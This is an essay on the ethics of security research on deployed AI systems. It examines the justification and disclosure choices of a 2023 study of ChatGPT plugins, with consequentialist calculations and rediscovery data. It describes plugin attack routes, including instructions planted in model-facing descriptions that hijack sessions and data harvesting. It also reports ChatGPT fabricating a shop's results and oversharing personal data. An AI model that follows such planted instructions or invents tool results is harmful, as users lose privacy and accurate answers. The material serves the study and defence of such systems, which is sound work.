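# The ethics of security research on deployed AI systems: benefits, duties and notice before publication

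## What is being studied, and what do the two kinds of ethics ask?

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems, usually so that the makers can repair them before criminals find them. Some now study deployed AI systems, which are AI products already in use, along with the add-ons and services connected to them. Such a study can protect many people, but it can also give attackers ideas or damage a small company's reputation. Some researchers now publish their moral reasoning along with their results. Much of that reasoning comes from two families of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and deontology, which judges them by duties and rights. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) used both in *LLM Platform Security* to defend a study of add-ons for OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT.

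### The people around a chatbot

ChatGPT as it stands in 2026 is an example of a deployed AI system. OpenAI, the vendor, runs it. Other companies, the third-party developers, build apps that link the chatbot to their own services. The examples in OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT* include Google Drive, Slack, the design tool Canva and the property site Zillow. A user installs an app, signs in to her account with the outside service if the service needs one, and approves the permissions. She can then ask for her project brief in an ordinary sentence, and ChatGPT fetches the file.

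Iqbal and colleagues described how the add-ons of 2023 worked, and the newer apps work in broadly the same way. The developer writes a plain-language description of what the add-on does and what data its server accepts, and the vendor's software feeds this description to the language model, the program that produces ChatGPT's replies. When the user types a request, the model uses the description to determine whether the add-on is relevant, fills in the data that the server requires and sends it off. The developer's server carries out the request and returns a result, which the model turns into an answer. User and developer almost never deal with each other directly. Because the description is in ordinary language, the model can interpret it too broadly or too narrowly. The apps that OpenAI introduced in October 2025 connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, according to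 MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Interacts With Multiple Apps Inside Conversations* (2025).

This relay carries a good deal of personal information. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation, relevant "memories" that ChatGPT has kept about the user, and the user's IP address, device details and approximate latitude and longitude. The developer's own terms and privacy policy then govern that data. What an app returns can also enter ChatGPT's answer, its memory of the user and the wording of its web searches. Some apps can take actions as well as read data. Eligible users can set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives, and for certain apps they can turn off the confirmation prompts, a setting that OpenAI describes as carrying elevated risk.

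The vendor is also a gatekeeper. OpenAI reviews outside apps before it lists them, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third-party devs* (2025) reported when submissions opened. It has a lot to watch over: OpenAI puts the number of apps that its Dots agents can reach at more than 4,000, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Moves ChatGPT Toward An Alternative To The Traditional App Store* (2026). (The word "plugin" has shifted along the way. In 2023 it meant a third-party add-on, roughly what OpenAI now calls an app. In 2026 it means a package that may hold several apps, or none.)

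An affected party is anyone whose interests or rights the research or its publication may touch. This includes users, the vendor, third-party developers and the researchers themselves. It also includes bystanders, who are easy to forget. For example, someone who emails a friend whose Gmail account is connected to ChatGPT may set off an automated task without ever having used ChatGPT.

### Listing, checking and attacking

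A user might ask a flat-finding app for two bedrooms near her office after mentioning her salary and a pregnancy earlier in the conversation. A dishonest developer would want both facts.

A researcher can begin with threat modelling, without looking at any real app. This standard technique in computer security is a systematic search for ways a system could go wrong, with the aim of making it safer. Iqbal and colleagues surveyed what each party could do, assumed that no party could trust another, and worked out how each could use its abilities against the rest. They then sorted the results by the attacker's goal into an attack taxonomy. The taxonomy should include old attacks as well as new ones, since its readers may be product managers deciding what to fix first. For the flat-hunting app, one entry would be that the developer collects more of the conversation than the search requires.

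The next activity is checking whether a real product has the properties such an attack would need. The researcher reads the app's published specification and finds, say, a free-text field for "anything else about the user". She installs the app on her own account, invents a salary and a pregnancy, searches for a flat and watches what the app requests. If the invented details go out, the route exists. This result reveals little about the developer's motives because, as Iqbal and colleagues stress, such properties may come from bugs, careless practice or a badly defined interface. It also doesn't show whether anyone has used the route.

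Carrying out the attack would be different. The researcher might publish her own flat-hunting app, let strangers use it and record their salaries. She would learn more about how well the attack works, but the strangers would lose some of their privacy.

This report calls research of the checking kind an attack-potential study. In such a study, researchers work out what an adversary could do to a system without doing it to anyone. Iqbal and colleagues made the same distinction, describing their aim as showing the potential for a broad set of attacks, "in contrast to demonstrating the existence or feasibility of a select few". The distinction is not exact, because a researcher who builds a malicious app and uses it against her own test account has carried out an attack with no victim, and even a careful checker sends requests to someone else's server.

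### Two theories and a trolley

Tadayoshi Kohno, one of the three researchers behind the plugin study, also wrote a guide to moral theory for his field with Yasemin Acar, a security researcher, and Wulf Loh, a moral philosopher. In *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*, Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) start from a thought experiment they credit to the philosopher Philippa Foot. A trolley without brakes is heading for five people tied to the track. An operator can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person instead. Should she divert it?

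A consequentialist will typically say yes, since one death is a better outcome than five. The deontologist in Kohno and colleagues' account says no, because the person on the other track has a right not to be killed and the operator has a matching duty not to kill, which saving five others does not cancel. People also disagree when they face the question, and their answers vary with culture.

A consequentialist theory combines an account of what makes an outcome good with the principle that an act is right if no available alternative has better consequences by that measure. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, measure outcomes by people's well-being, which they may understand as happiness, as getting what one prefers, or as a list of goods such as health and safety. These measures can conflict in security. For example, many people would prefer not to wait for software updates,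 but skipping them makes those people less safe. Even if a study's benefits exceed its harms, it fails the consequentialist test if the researchers could have done it in a way that turned out better.

Consequentialists disagree about what to evaluate. An act consequentialist evaluates the single decision. A rule consequentialist asks which general rules would produce the best results if people followed them, and calls an act right when it conforms to those rules, even if it does net harm on this occasion. Suppose a researcher knows that a particular developer will ignore any warning. Telling the developer first would achieve nothing in this case, so an act consequentialist may advise her to skip it. A rule consequentialist would ask what would happen if every researcher felt free to make that guess. Kohno and colleagues take the act view in their own analyses because they built their scenarios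 to test single decisions rather than rules for the field.

They also disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual or expected outcome. Suppose that if a researcher publishes a flaw at once, there is a 90% chance that the developer repairs it in time and 100 users escape a theft, and a 10% chance that a thief reads the paper first and robs 2,000 people who would otherwise have been safe. She publishes, and the developer repairs the flaw in time. She acted rightly if judged by the actual outcome. But the expected outcome, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, was 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −110, or 110 more people robbed on average than if she had stayed silent, so by that standard she acted wrongly. Kohno and colleagues phrase the expected-outcome standard more loosely, asking whether the act was *likely* to do net good. Publishing passes that test because it had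 a 90% chance of doing good. The looser wording is therefore a poor guide when a modest benefit is probable and a disaster is possible but unlikely.

Deontologists start from what people owe each other. Some duties are negative (do not harm) and others are positive (give people what they have a claim to). In modern versions, each duty corresponds to someone's right. A consequentialist may let one person suffer badly if others gain enough, but a deontologist holds that the duty is owed to that person and that benefits to others do not discharge it. Deontologists also consider motive. In Kant's view, a researcher who submits her project to an ethics board only because the university requires it obeys a rule but does not act morally.

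Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century philosopher behind the version that Kohno and colleagues use, argued that people can reason about what to do and so govern themselves, and that everyone must therefore treat them as "ends and never purely as means". Because of the word "purely", the rule allows a researcher to install a stranger's app and so use the stranger's labour as a means to a paper. It forbids treating the developer or the app's users only as means, as if their own purposes and choices did not count.

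The flat "no" in the trolley case depends on treating duties as absolute, which Kohno and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification they make. Many duties are more plausibly pro tanto, meaning that they count in every case but give way to a more pressing duty. A deontologist who held that view of the duty not to kill could consistently divert the trolley. She would still have to explain why the duty to the five was more pressing, and "five is more than one" would be a consequentialist's answer. Kohno and colleagues recommend neither theory and note that there are others, such as virtue ethics, which centres on the character of the person acting.

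### Whom to tell, and when

Both theories bear on what a researcher does once she has found a weakness. CERT/CC is a centre that helps finders and vendors deal with each other, and its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lays out the finder's options. She can keep everything private. She can publish part of what she knows and hold back the details an attacker would need. She can publish everything immediately (full disclosure), on the grounds that customers deserve to know and that publicity will force the vendor to act. Or she can practise coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix the flaw and giving them time before she tells the public.

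In CERT/CC's description of coordination, the finder proposes a timetable, but the vendor cannot veto publication. If the vendor does not answer or will not agree to a timetable, the finder may publish when the time runs out. Coordination can also take several rounds and involve several parties. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* describes a loop in which the finder keeps asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

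An older name for the same practice is "responsible disclosure", but CERT/CC, Microsoft and others prefer "coordinated". CERT/CC finds "responsible" too vague and objects that it shifts attention from the flaw to who is good or bad. Kohno and colleagues add that the term builds in one side's view of what responsible behaviour is. That seems right, because someone who believes that immediate publication protects the public best thinks that she is the responsible one, and the older name implies without argument that she is not. In another version of its page, CERT/CC objects instead that the responsible goal is a fix for users, which merely informing the vendor may not achieve.

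### From Belmont to Menlo

Few security researchers work directly from Kant or the utilitarians. They usually follow a short list of principles with medical origins. In 1974, after public reports of abuse, the US Congress set up a commission to state the ethics of research on human beings, and the commission produced the Belmont Report. Sources date the report differently. Kohno and colleagues' long paper gives 1976, the year of a four-day meeting at the Belmont conference centre that gave the report its name. *Access Other Reports by the National Commission*, a list kept by OHRP, the US office for research protections, gives 30 September 1978. The official text in *Read the Belmont Report*, from the US health department (HHS), is dated 18 April 1979, when the government issued it for public comment. A shorter companion article by Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023), *Computer Security Research, Moral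 Dilemmas, and Ethical Frameworks*, also gives April 1979, which is the date to use for publication.

The commissioners named three principles: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. US regulations then based protection on a definition of "human subject" that fits medicine better than software. A human subject is a living person about whom the researcher obtains data by intervening or interacting with that person, or obtains identifiable private information. Someone who reads an app's specification and tests the app on her own account may therefore have no human subjects, even if publishing her paper later harms the app's users.

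Dittrich and Kenneally (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, tried to close that gap for computing. The working group they led, funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, issued a first version for comment in December 2011 and an amended one in August 2012, according to the report's catalogue entry. They proposed that reviewers consider whether research could harm anyone, including people who are not its subjects. They also asked researchers to identify everyone with a stake in the work, including malicious actors, since a published flaw can show them how to attack. They added respect for law and public interest to Belmont's three principles.

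Dittrich and Kenneally attach no moral theory to their principles, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Menlo principle | What it requires | Kind of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent; respect for people's right to decide their own interests, including people who are not the target of the research | Deontological |
| Beneficence | Do not harm; maximise probable benefits and minimise probable harms | Mainly consequentialist, judged by expected outcomes |
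| Justice | Equal consideration for each person; fair sharing of benefits and burdens | Mainly deontological |
| Respect for law and public interest | Legal due diligence; openness about methods and results; accountability | Deontological in its duties, consequentialist where it appeals to the public interest |

Beneficence involves both duties and results. "Do not harm" sounds like a duty, and the Belmont commissioners cited the physiologist Claude Bernard for the view that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others. But they also conceded that finding out what is harmful may expose people to risk. Dittrich and Kenneally give more weight to results. They write that beneficence does not require researchers to eliminate all harm, and that researchers should weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society. Justice also involves both duties and results. It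 concerns who bears a burden, which a simple total of benefits leaves out, but Dittrich and Kenneally's discussion of publishing vulnerabilities under this principle is largely about results. They warn that attackers may exploit a published flaw faster than anyone can repair it.

Kenneally and Bailey report in *Cyber-security Research Ethics Dialogue & Strategy Workshop* that participants at a May 2013 workshop in San Francisco asked whether a "utilitarian bias" in the field was increasingly serving to justify controversial studies. The Menlo principles leave room for such a bias because Dittrich and Kenneally do not rank the four principles. Kohno and colleagues point out that anyone who reasons from several principles needs rules for which takes priority when they conflict.

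## How did the ChatGPT plugin researchers justify their study?

Iqbal and colleagues justified their study directly from consequentialism and deontology rather than through the four Menlo principles. They published their reasoning as five questions they had asked themselves, each about one decision in the project. They decided what to study by weighing benefits against harms. For disclosure, they found this comparison too uncertain and argued from rights instead.

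### How the study worked

OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023, and by 1 August its store held 799 of them. The researchers analysed 268 plugins from the store as it stood on 6 June, plus a few from later dates, and finished on 31 July.

The researchers drafted their attack taxonomy before they examined the plugins. They collected known attacks from older platforms that host outside software, such as the web, smartphones and internet-connected household devices, and kept those that a plugin, a user or OpenAI could carry out. To find new attacks, they used attack trees, which start from an attacker's goal and branch into ways of achieving it. They paid particular attention to problems that could arise because plugins are described in ordinary language. The three researchers met several times over two months to revise the taxonomy.

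Developers described each plugin in two files. The manifest contained one description for users and another for the language model, and the specification listed the requests and data that the developer's server accepted. The researchers downloaded the manifests from OpenAI's store, used a program to request the specification from each developer's server, and fetched the privacy policies.

Then they read the files by hand. They noted what each plugin offered, what data it collected and whether users had to link an account, and checked these notes against the taxonomy. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it in ChatGPT and tested the feature that worried them. They revised their list of attacks when a test revealed a new kind or showed that a listed one could not work.

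### What they found

Iqbal and colleagues counted the plugins that showed the capability for each goal an attacker might have. Thirty-five could harvest user data, about one in eight if all came from the June set. Twelve could intercept requests that a user meant for a different plugin, six could take control of a ChatGPT session, and two could take over a user's machine. One plugin can serve several goals, so adding these figures would not give the number of risky plugins.

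The two plugins that could take over a machine helped programmers manage remote computers. One asked for the user's password or private key, and the other asked the user to add the plugin's own key to the computer's list of authorised keys. A dishonest developer could use that access to seize the computer, and so could anyone who broke into an honest developer's systems. But a plugin needs access to a remote computer to manage it, so this count includes plugins that were doing what they advertised. The researchers mainly criticise the platform, which they think should support such services without making users give critical credentials to strangers.

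In one of the six session cases, the developer of a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions used the plugin description meant for the model to tell ChatGPT always to reply in English. Once a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT replied in English for the rest of the session, even to someone who wrote in another language and never used the plugin. That instruction does little harm, but a malicious developer could use the same route to give a worse one, such as an instruction to collect the conversation.

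All these counts measure what plugins could do. Iqbal stressed in a summary published in December 2023 that the team had not assessed whether any plugin actually did these things.

### Was it right to share a list of attacks?

A published list of attacks can help both defenders and attackers, so the researchers asked whether it was right to develop and share one. They treated the two steps as a single decision because a list that nobody else saw would have few consequences, good or bad. They argued that a shared list allows people who build or study chatbot platforms to discuss how to prevent flaws and which ones carry the most risk. Attackers may be developing their own methods in secret, and they could do serious harm if they strike before defenders have had that discussion. The researchers concluded that the benefits outweigh the harms.

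The researchers describe the harm that might follow if they didn't share the list, but they never say what harm sharing it might cause. One obvious possibility is that the list could give someone an idea for an attack. Their remark about secret attackers may be meant to answer this, since people who had already worked out the list's contents would learn little from it. But they say only that such attackers *may* exist, and they don't estimate how much an attacker would learn from the list. Their conclusion could still be right, but they present only one side of the comparison.

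There is some evidence for the claimed benefit to defenders. In *SECGPT*, Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) proposed a design for chatbot platforms that isolates apps from one another. The plugin researchers had recommended this kind of isolation because all of a user's plugins ran in the same conversation, which exposed the user's dealings with one plugin to the others. However, all three plugin researchers, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, helped design SecGPT, and they would have known about the attacks even if they had published nothing. A defence by someone who learned of the problem from the published list would be stronger evidence.

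### Was it right to test the list on a real product?

The researchers give three reasons for applying their taxonomy to ChatGPT rather than stopping at the taxonomy itself. First, experimenting with real plugins improved the taxonomy, which added to the benefits they had already claimed for it. Second, attackers may be operating undetected, so it is useful to understand the actual risks before they become apparent. Third, the researchers attacked no one, since they studied only what plugins could do if their developers were adversaries.

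The researchers' claim that the experiments improved their taxonomy is consistent with their method, since they revised it whenever a plugin surprised them. Their claim that the experiments helped them understand actual risks also has some merit. An invented plugin store would have kept real developers out of the paper, but it could not have shown that real plugins asked for passwords or received more of a conversation than they needed. Platform designers could also dismiss an invented example much more easily.

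The researchers list attacking no one among the "key benefits" of the experiment, but leaving people unharmed is not a benefit of testing ChatGPT, because they would also have left people unharmed without the experiment. They could mean that the test did little harm, which is a claim about the harms to be weighed against the benefits. Or they could mean that they respected a duty, which is a deontological justification. They present the point as part of their consequentialist analysis and don't say which they intend.

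The researchers also don't name any harms or state a conclusion in their justification, though doing the study implies that they thought it was justified. They leave out at least one possible harm, which is damage to a plugin's reputation. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that copycat plugins could damage the reputation of the originals. Their own paper could also damage the reputations of the many plugins it names as risky.

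### The plugin they decided not to publish

The researchers suspected that OpenAI's review of plugins was weak. They could have tested this by building a plugin with bad properties and submitting it. They considered a restrained version, which might collect private information but never use it. This would have produced concrete experimental evidence about the review process, but it might have harmed users by accident whatever precautions the researchers took. They added that the experiment would tell them little, because people already knew that one person reviewed every published plugin. They decided that the harms outweighed the benefits and published no plugins.

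This is the most complete of their consequentialist answers, because they name a benefit and a harm and also consider how much the experiment would add to existing knowledge. The evidence for that last step is the weakest part. They support the claim about a single reviewer with a Twitter post joking about having "to personally test 100's of chatgpt plugins". Even if one person did all the reviewing, that would not show how many harmful plugins got through.

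The researchers had better evidence in their own results. The store listed a plugin that asked users to pay to continue, although OpenAI prohibited developers from charging for plugins. It also listed one with misspellings in its description, although OpenAI required correct grammar. Several plugins included instructions to ChatGPT in the data they returned, which OpenAI also barred. These cases show that the review missed violations or that OpenAI tolerated them. They don't show whether a reviewer would have caught a plugin that secretly stole data, which is what the experiment would have tested. Still, they reduce what the experiment could add, and the researchers found them by examining plugins already in the store, without risking users' data.

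The researchers could have run a more cautious experiment by submitting the plugin and withdrawing it as soon as OpenAI approved it, so that few users, if any, would have installed it. Their argument that the experiment could accidentally harm users would then have been much weaker. But the reviewer would still have spent time on a deceptive submission without agreeing to take part in an experiment.

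Kohno and colleagues describe an earlier study with the same problem. Researchers submitted vulnerable code to open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, to see whether the projects would accept it. Open-source developers and security researchers both judged this unethical, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The researchers and their ethics board had missed that the study was research on human beings. In explaining their own refusal, the plugin researchers mention the danger to users but not the deception of OpenAI's reviewer. A deontologist could have rejected the experiment for the deception alone, without estimating its harms and benefits.

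The refusal also gives readers some reason to trust the other answers. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers not to use moral theories to justify a path they have already chosen, and ask them to accept that sometimes the answer is "no". The plugin team knew the warning, since Kohno helped to write both papers. They say that they asked about the risky plugin as part of the research process, and they answered no. Readers cannot check when the team asked each question, but a list of five approvals would have given them more reason to suspect that the team was justifying decisions it had already made.

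### Why they told OpenAI first

By the time they turned to disclosure, the researchers had three answers that depended on consequences. They could have continued in the same way. Telling OpenAI before the public might give it time to protect users, or it might only delay a warning that users needed. They decided that too much was unknown about the future of language models, the systems built on them and the abilities of attackers. They cited Kohno, Acar and Loh for the general point that weighing outcomes is hard under uncertainty. Their deontological analysis, by contrast, gave what they call a "clear and conservative conclusion", so they relied on that. Their argument is short enough to set out in full:

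1. The people who run OpenAI have rights.
2. Among these is a right to learn the findings, and to have a chance to respond, before the paper becomes public.
3. So the researchers ought to share the findings with OpenAI before they publish.

Few people would dispute the first step. It gives the rights to the people who run OpenAI, which avoids the question of whether a company can have moral rights. The conclusion follows from the second step, so the argument depends on it. Yet the researchers introduce that step with "we believe" and give no reason for it.

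Iqbal and colleagues don't say why OpenAI had a right to respond. They could have given several reasons, for example that anyone whom a paper criticises deserves a hearing, or that OpenAI needed time to protect its users. A hearing requires only enough time to read the paper and reply, whereas protecting users may require time to change the product. Without a reason, they can't say how long OpenAI should have had to respond. They also don't say when they notified OpenAI. They finished their analysis on 31 July 2023 and posted the first version of the paper on 19 September, so OpenAI could have had the complete findings for at most about seven weeks before publication.

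The researchers don't defend this change of method enough. Nobody knew how language models or attackers would develop when the researchers decided to share the taxonomy either, yet they made that decision by weighing sharing against silence. Perhaps they thought that choice was easier, while the best time to publish depends on whether OpenAI or an attacker would move faster. That would be a reasonable distinction, but they don't make it.

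The deontological conclusion may also look clear because the researchers consider so few rights. They ask what they owe the people who run OpenAI and, later, plugin developers, but not whether users have a right to hear without delay about a risk to their own passwords and conversations. Anyone who thinks users have that right would have to decide whether it outweighs OpenAI's right to notice before publication. OpenAI's right might well come first, but showing that would take an argument about priority as well as a belief that the right exists.

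### Why they told the plugin developers

The researchers used features of existing plugins as evidence of what an adversarial plugin could do. They informed the plugins' developers, arguing that developers had a right to know about findings relevant to their products. They acknowledge that someone might argue this was unnecessary, since they had not looked for vulnerabilities in any plugin or attacked one.

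Iqbal and colleagues also assert this right without arguing for it, and they describe it in two ways. In the main text, they say that developers have a right to know "before the public". In the ethics discussion at the end, they say only that developers have a right to know about the analyses. Neither version includes a chance to respond, which they had said OpenAI was due. They report that they informed the developers, but not when. Telling a developer on the morning of publication would count as telling them before the public, but would leave them little time to act.

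The researchers' findings justify the study better than the reason they give. For example, they found that a plugin for saving conversations as PDF files received a user's login credentials along with the rest of the conversation. They name the plugin and point out that its privacy policy said it did not collect, store or share any personal information. They also found two plugins with the same name and code but different hosts. They name both hosts and say that the plugins' functions matched the business of one, but that they could not verify whether the other had malicious intent.

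Statements like these can hurt a small company even when they are accurate, because a customer may remember the suspicion and forget the qualification. The developer may also know something the researchers don't, such as an innocent reason for the duplicate. Both are reasons to tell developers early enough for them to correct a mistake. They apply whether or not the researchers had found a vulnerability in the technical sense, so the objection that the researchers had no need to tell developers is much weaker.

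### What OpenAI and the developers replied

OpenAI replied that it appreciated the effort to keep its platform secure but had determined that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers wrote back that, in their assessment, the issues put the platform, users and plugins at risk, and that OpenAI should take them seriously. They report no further answer on this point or reasons for OpenAI's view.

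The researchers and OpenAI may have been answering different questions. If "the platform" means OpenAI's own computers and accounts, a plugin that receives too much of a conversation does not endanger it, although it may well endanger the user. This reading works less well for the plugins that could take control of a ChatGPT session, since the session is part of OpenAI's product. The exchange is known only from the researchers' summary, so it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI had no case.

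OpenAI also asked them to report problems with the language model itself, such as invented content and ignored instructions, to a different forum where its own researchers could address them. One of the findings was probably a problem of this kind. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for shoes with two shopping plugins enabled, it returned the same products for both, although one shop very likely sold only beauty and health products and the links to its shoes did not work. ChatGPT had apparently made up that shop's response. The researchers reported the problems with the model again, as OpenAI had suggested.

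At least one developer replied that it had already reported the same problem to OpenAI, because only OpenAI could fix it, and that OpenAI had not done so. The researchers do not identify the developer or the problem, but they describe a case that shows how a plugin can have a problem its developer cannot fix. The developer of a travel plugin had told ChatGPT that there was no need to ask users for personal information such as names or email addresses. The researchers gave ChatGPT a name, an email address, a date of birth and some health problems, and then asked it to arrange a trip. Although the developer's instruction was sensible, ChatGPT controlled what was sent to the plugin, and it sent all of this information.

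If the unnamed developer's account is right, OpenAI had heard about at least one of these problems from two separate sources and still had not fixed it. This is only one case, and OpenAI's side is missing. But it shows that notifying developers can have a practical benefit, which the researchers' argument from rights did not mention. The researchers notified developers because they believed they had a duty to, and by doing so learned that a private report to OpenAI had not been enough.

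OpenAI stopped new plugin installations and conversations on 19 March 2024 and let existing conversations run until 9 April, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its community forum. By the time Iqbal and colleagues published the conference version of their paper on 16 October 2024, a similarly structured feature called Actions had replaced plugins. TechTarget reported that the company Salt Security had found vulnerabilities in plugins and then in Actions, and that it declined to give details of the Actions vulnerabilities until OpenAI had been able to fix them.

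## Do the expected benefits outweigh the harms?

The plugin researchers did not quantify the benefits and harms they weighed. Checking that kind of reasoning requires a fuller list of both, some idea of how likely each one is, and a comparison with the researchers' alternatives, including doing nothing. The comparison with doing nothing is the hardest because it depends on whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

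### What counts on each side

The most obvious benefit of this research is that people can fix the flaws it finds. A developer who learns that her add-on collects passwords can stop collecting them, and a vendor can change the platform so that no add-on can ask for them. Publishing the findings also helps people whom a private report would not reach. Even if the flaw is never fixed, a user who reads about the risk can disconnect an app or keep her medical history out of the conversation. People who build other systems can avoid the same mistake or design a defence against it.

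The most obvious harm is that publishing a flaw shows attackers where to look. Developers also have to spend time on the report and may lose customers over it. Testing can also do harm before anyone publishes. USENIX, the association that runs one of the main security conferences, asked authors in its 2025 ethics guidelines to consider the computing power and staff time that testing a live service uses, and the risk of corrupting the service.

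Publication can do harm even if no attacker reads the paper. Kohno and colleagues imagine a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and stipulate that nobody will ever exploit it. Patients who hear about the flaw may still have the implant removed and lose its benefits. A ChatGPT user has less at stake, but a headline about leaking apps could scare her into giving up one that was useful and safe.

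These benefits and harms count only to the extent that the researchers' choice affects them. If another honest researcher would have reported the flaw a week later, the first report only brings the repair forward by a week. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, similarly argues that a report's value depends partly on the chance that attackers would exploit the flaw before another well-meaning finder reported it.

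### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Researchers have found the same kind of flaw in many add-ons, and a successful attack on any one of them does H = 100 units of harm to its users. The chance of an attack on an open flaw is q = 0.15 if nobody publishes and r = 0.5 if the researchers publish. Developers repair a share f of the flaws. The expected harm per flaw is the share still open, 1 − f, times the chance of attack, times H.

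| Choice | Share repaired (f) | Chance of attack if still open | Expected cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0.15 | 15 |
| Private notice only | 30% | 0.15 | 10.5 |
| Notice, then publication; strong response | 80% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Notice, then publication; weaker response | 60% | 0.5 | 20 |

Private notice is better than silence. Publication might be better still, because developers who ignored a private email may act when their customers can read about the problem. But it also more than triples the danger to everyone whose developer still does nothing. If developers repair fewer than 79% of the flaws, publication does more harm than private notice alone.

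That comparison leaves out publication's benefits to everyone else. If developers repair only 60% of the flaws, the expected harm is 20 with publication and 10.5 with private notice, so publication is better only if its wider benefits, such as safer designs on other platforms, exceed 9.5 per flaw. The researchers could also publish but withhold the details an attacker would need. If this keeps r down to 0.3 without weakening the response, the expected harm falls to 12, and the wider benefits need to exceed only 1.5. A consequentialist would have to rule out this option before publishing everything.

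The example leaves out how long repairs take, although a repair that takes a year protects people less than one that takes a week. It also leaves out false alarms, the costs to developers, and users who protect themselves. It treats all flaws as equally serious, when the ones that stay open may be the hardest to repair and the most dangerous. It treats f and r as independent, although a more prominent announcement would probably raise both. But it does show that the most important facts are how likely attackers are to find a flaw on their own and how much publication changes the behaviour of developers and attackers.

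### Would attackers have found the flaw anyway?

Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that the expected benefits of finding flaws often do not outweigh the harms, and he found little evidence that disclosing flaws does any good. He compared two choices for the first person to find a flaw. If she tells the vendor, the vendor releases a fix and announces the flaw at the same time. Attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement and break into the computers of people who have not installed the fix. The cost of those break-ins is C_pub.

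If she tells nobody, there may be no break-ins at all. But an attacker may find the flaw independently. He and his associates then exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until someone notices and the public round of break-ins follows. If p is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure lowers the expected cost only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

Suppose the secret attacks would cause 20 units of harm and the public ones 80. Disclosure then reduces expected harm only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. The threshold is high because disclosure makes the public attacks certain, whereas they would otherwise happen only if someone rediscovered the flaw.

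To estimate p, Rescorla looked for signs that finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer to find. Two people searching the same program are more likely to find the same flaws if few remain. He examined four operating systems released between 1996 and 2000, and 1,391 flaws from a public database. Most of his tests showed no clear decline in the rate at which people found new flaws. On the reading most favourable to disclosure, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years, so people would eventually find nearly all of them.

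Even on that reading Rescorla found no net benefit, but this result depends on discounting later harms, which is debatable. If attackers will eventually rediscover every flaw, then p = 1 and, without discounting, disclosure is better whenever the secret attacks do any harm. Rescorla discounted later harms at between 3% and 12% a year, as economists discount later sums of money. At 3%, disclosure is worthwhile only if rediscovery by an attacker would do about 12% more harm than disclosure, and at 12%, only if it would do about 52% more. Money earns interest, which is a reason to prefer a dollar now, but it is less clear that having one's identity stolen in three years is less bad than having it stolen today. A better reason to value delay is that people may have stopped using the software by then, which Rescorla mentions but leaves out of his calculation.

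Critics also doubted that rediscovery was rare. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question that had been studied too little. Ozment (2005) examined it with better data in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He traced the age of flaws in one version of the operating system OpenBSD and found that the supply of flaws seemed to be shrinking, although he warned that models without shrinkage might also fit the data. In Microsoft's security bulletins, he found 14 flaws that more than one party had discovered independently, nearly 8% of the total.

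Later researchers had more data but got very different answers. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had obtained rare access to more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept private. Outsiders had found only 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years, according to CyberScoop. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated a rediscovery rate of 12.7% from more than 2,600 flaws. The rate ranged from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android phone system, and for both products more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

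The two teams measured different things. RAND started from flaws in a private collection and checked whether they had become public. In *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, a 2017 presentation of the study, Lillian Ablon of RAND cautioned that the results apply only to similar collections, and that comparing several private collections would have been better. The security company Flashpoint objected that some of the software may have become obsolete during the study, and that RAND probably lacked the date of the second discovery. It also quoted RAND's own suggestion that people who develop private exploits may look for different flaws from people who intend to report them. That would make the RAND rate too low for an ordinary researcher's purposes. But a second finder in Herr and colleagues' data need not be an attacker, so their rate may overstate the danger. The argument depends on how often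 attackers find flaws that honest researchers have found, and neither team measured that.

If p were nevertheless 12.7%, disclosure would pass Rescorla's test only if the secret attacks did nearly seven times as much damage as the public ones. That seems unlikely for most flaws. But Rescorla himself supplies two reasons not to conclude that researchers who study chatbots should keep quiet.

He assumes in his inequality that a vendor cannot repair a flaw without alerting attackers to it, and notes in passing that the calculation changes if quiet repair is possible. Quiet repair was difficult for the software he studied, because attackers could reportedly take a repair apart to see what it fixed, and users took months to install it. A company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can often change it for everyone at once, and attackers receive no copy of the repair to take apart. A flaw in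 several hundred developers' add-ons is harder to repair quietly, but those developers also run their own servers, so users would still have little to install.

Rescorla also limits his argument to new instances of known kinds of flaw, and says that research into new kinds may well be worthwhile. A study showing that an add-on can take over a chatbot session through its plain-language description may teach the field much more than another report of a familiar programming error. Ariel Waissbein of Core Security made a similar point in reply to Rescorla in June 2004, arguing that the benefit comes when the security community learns from its mistakes and finds general solutions. This reasoning favours the first study of plugins much more than the tenth. USENIX similarly warns that an action whose benefits once outweighed its harms may no longer be justified, because earlier results have already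 delivered the benefits.

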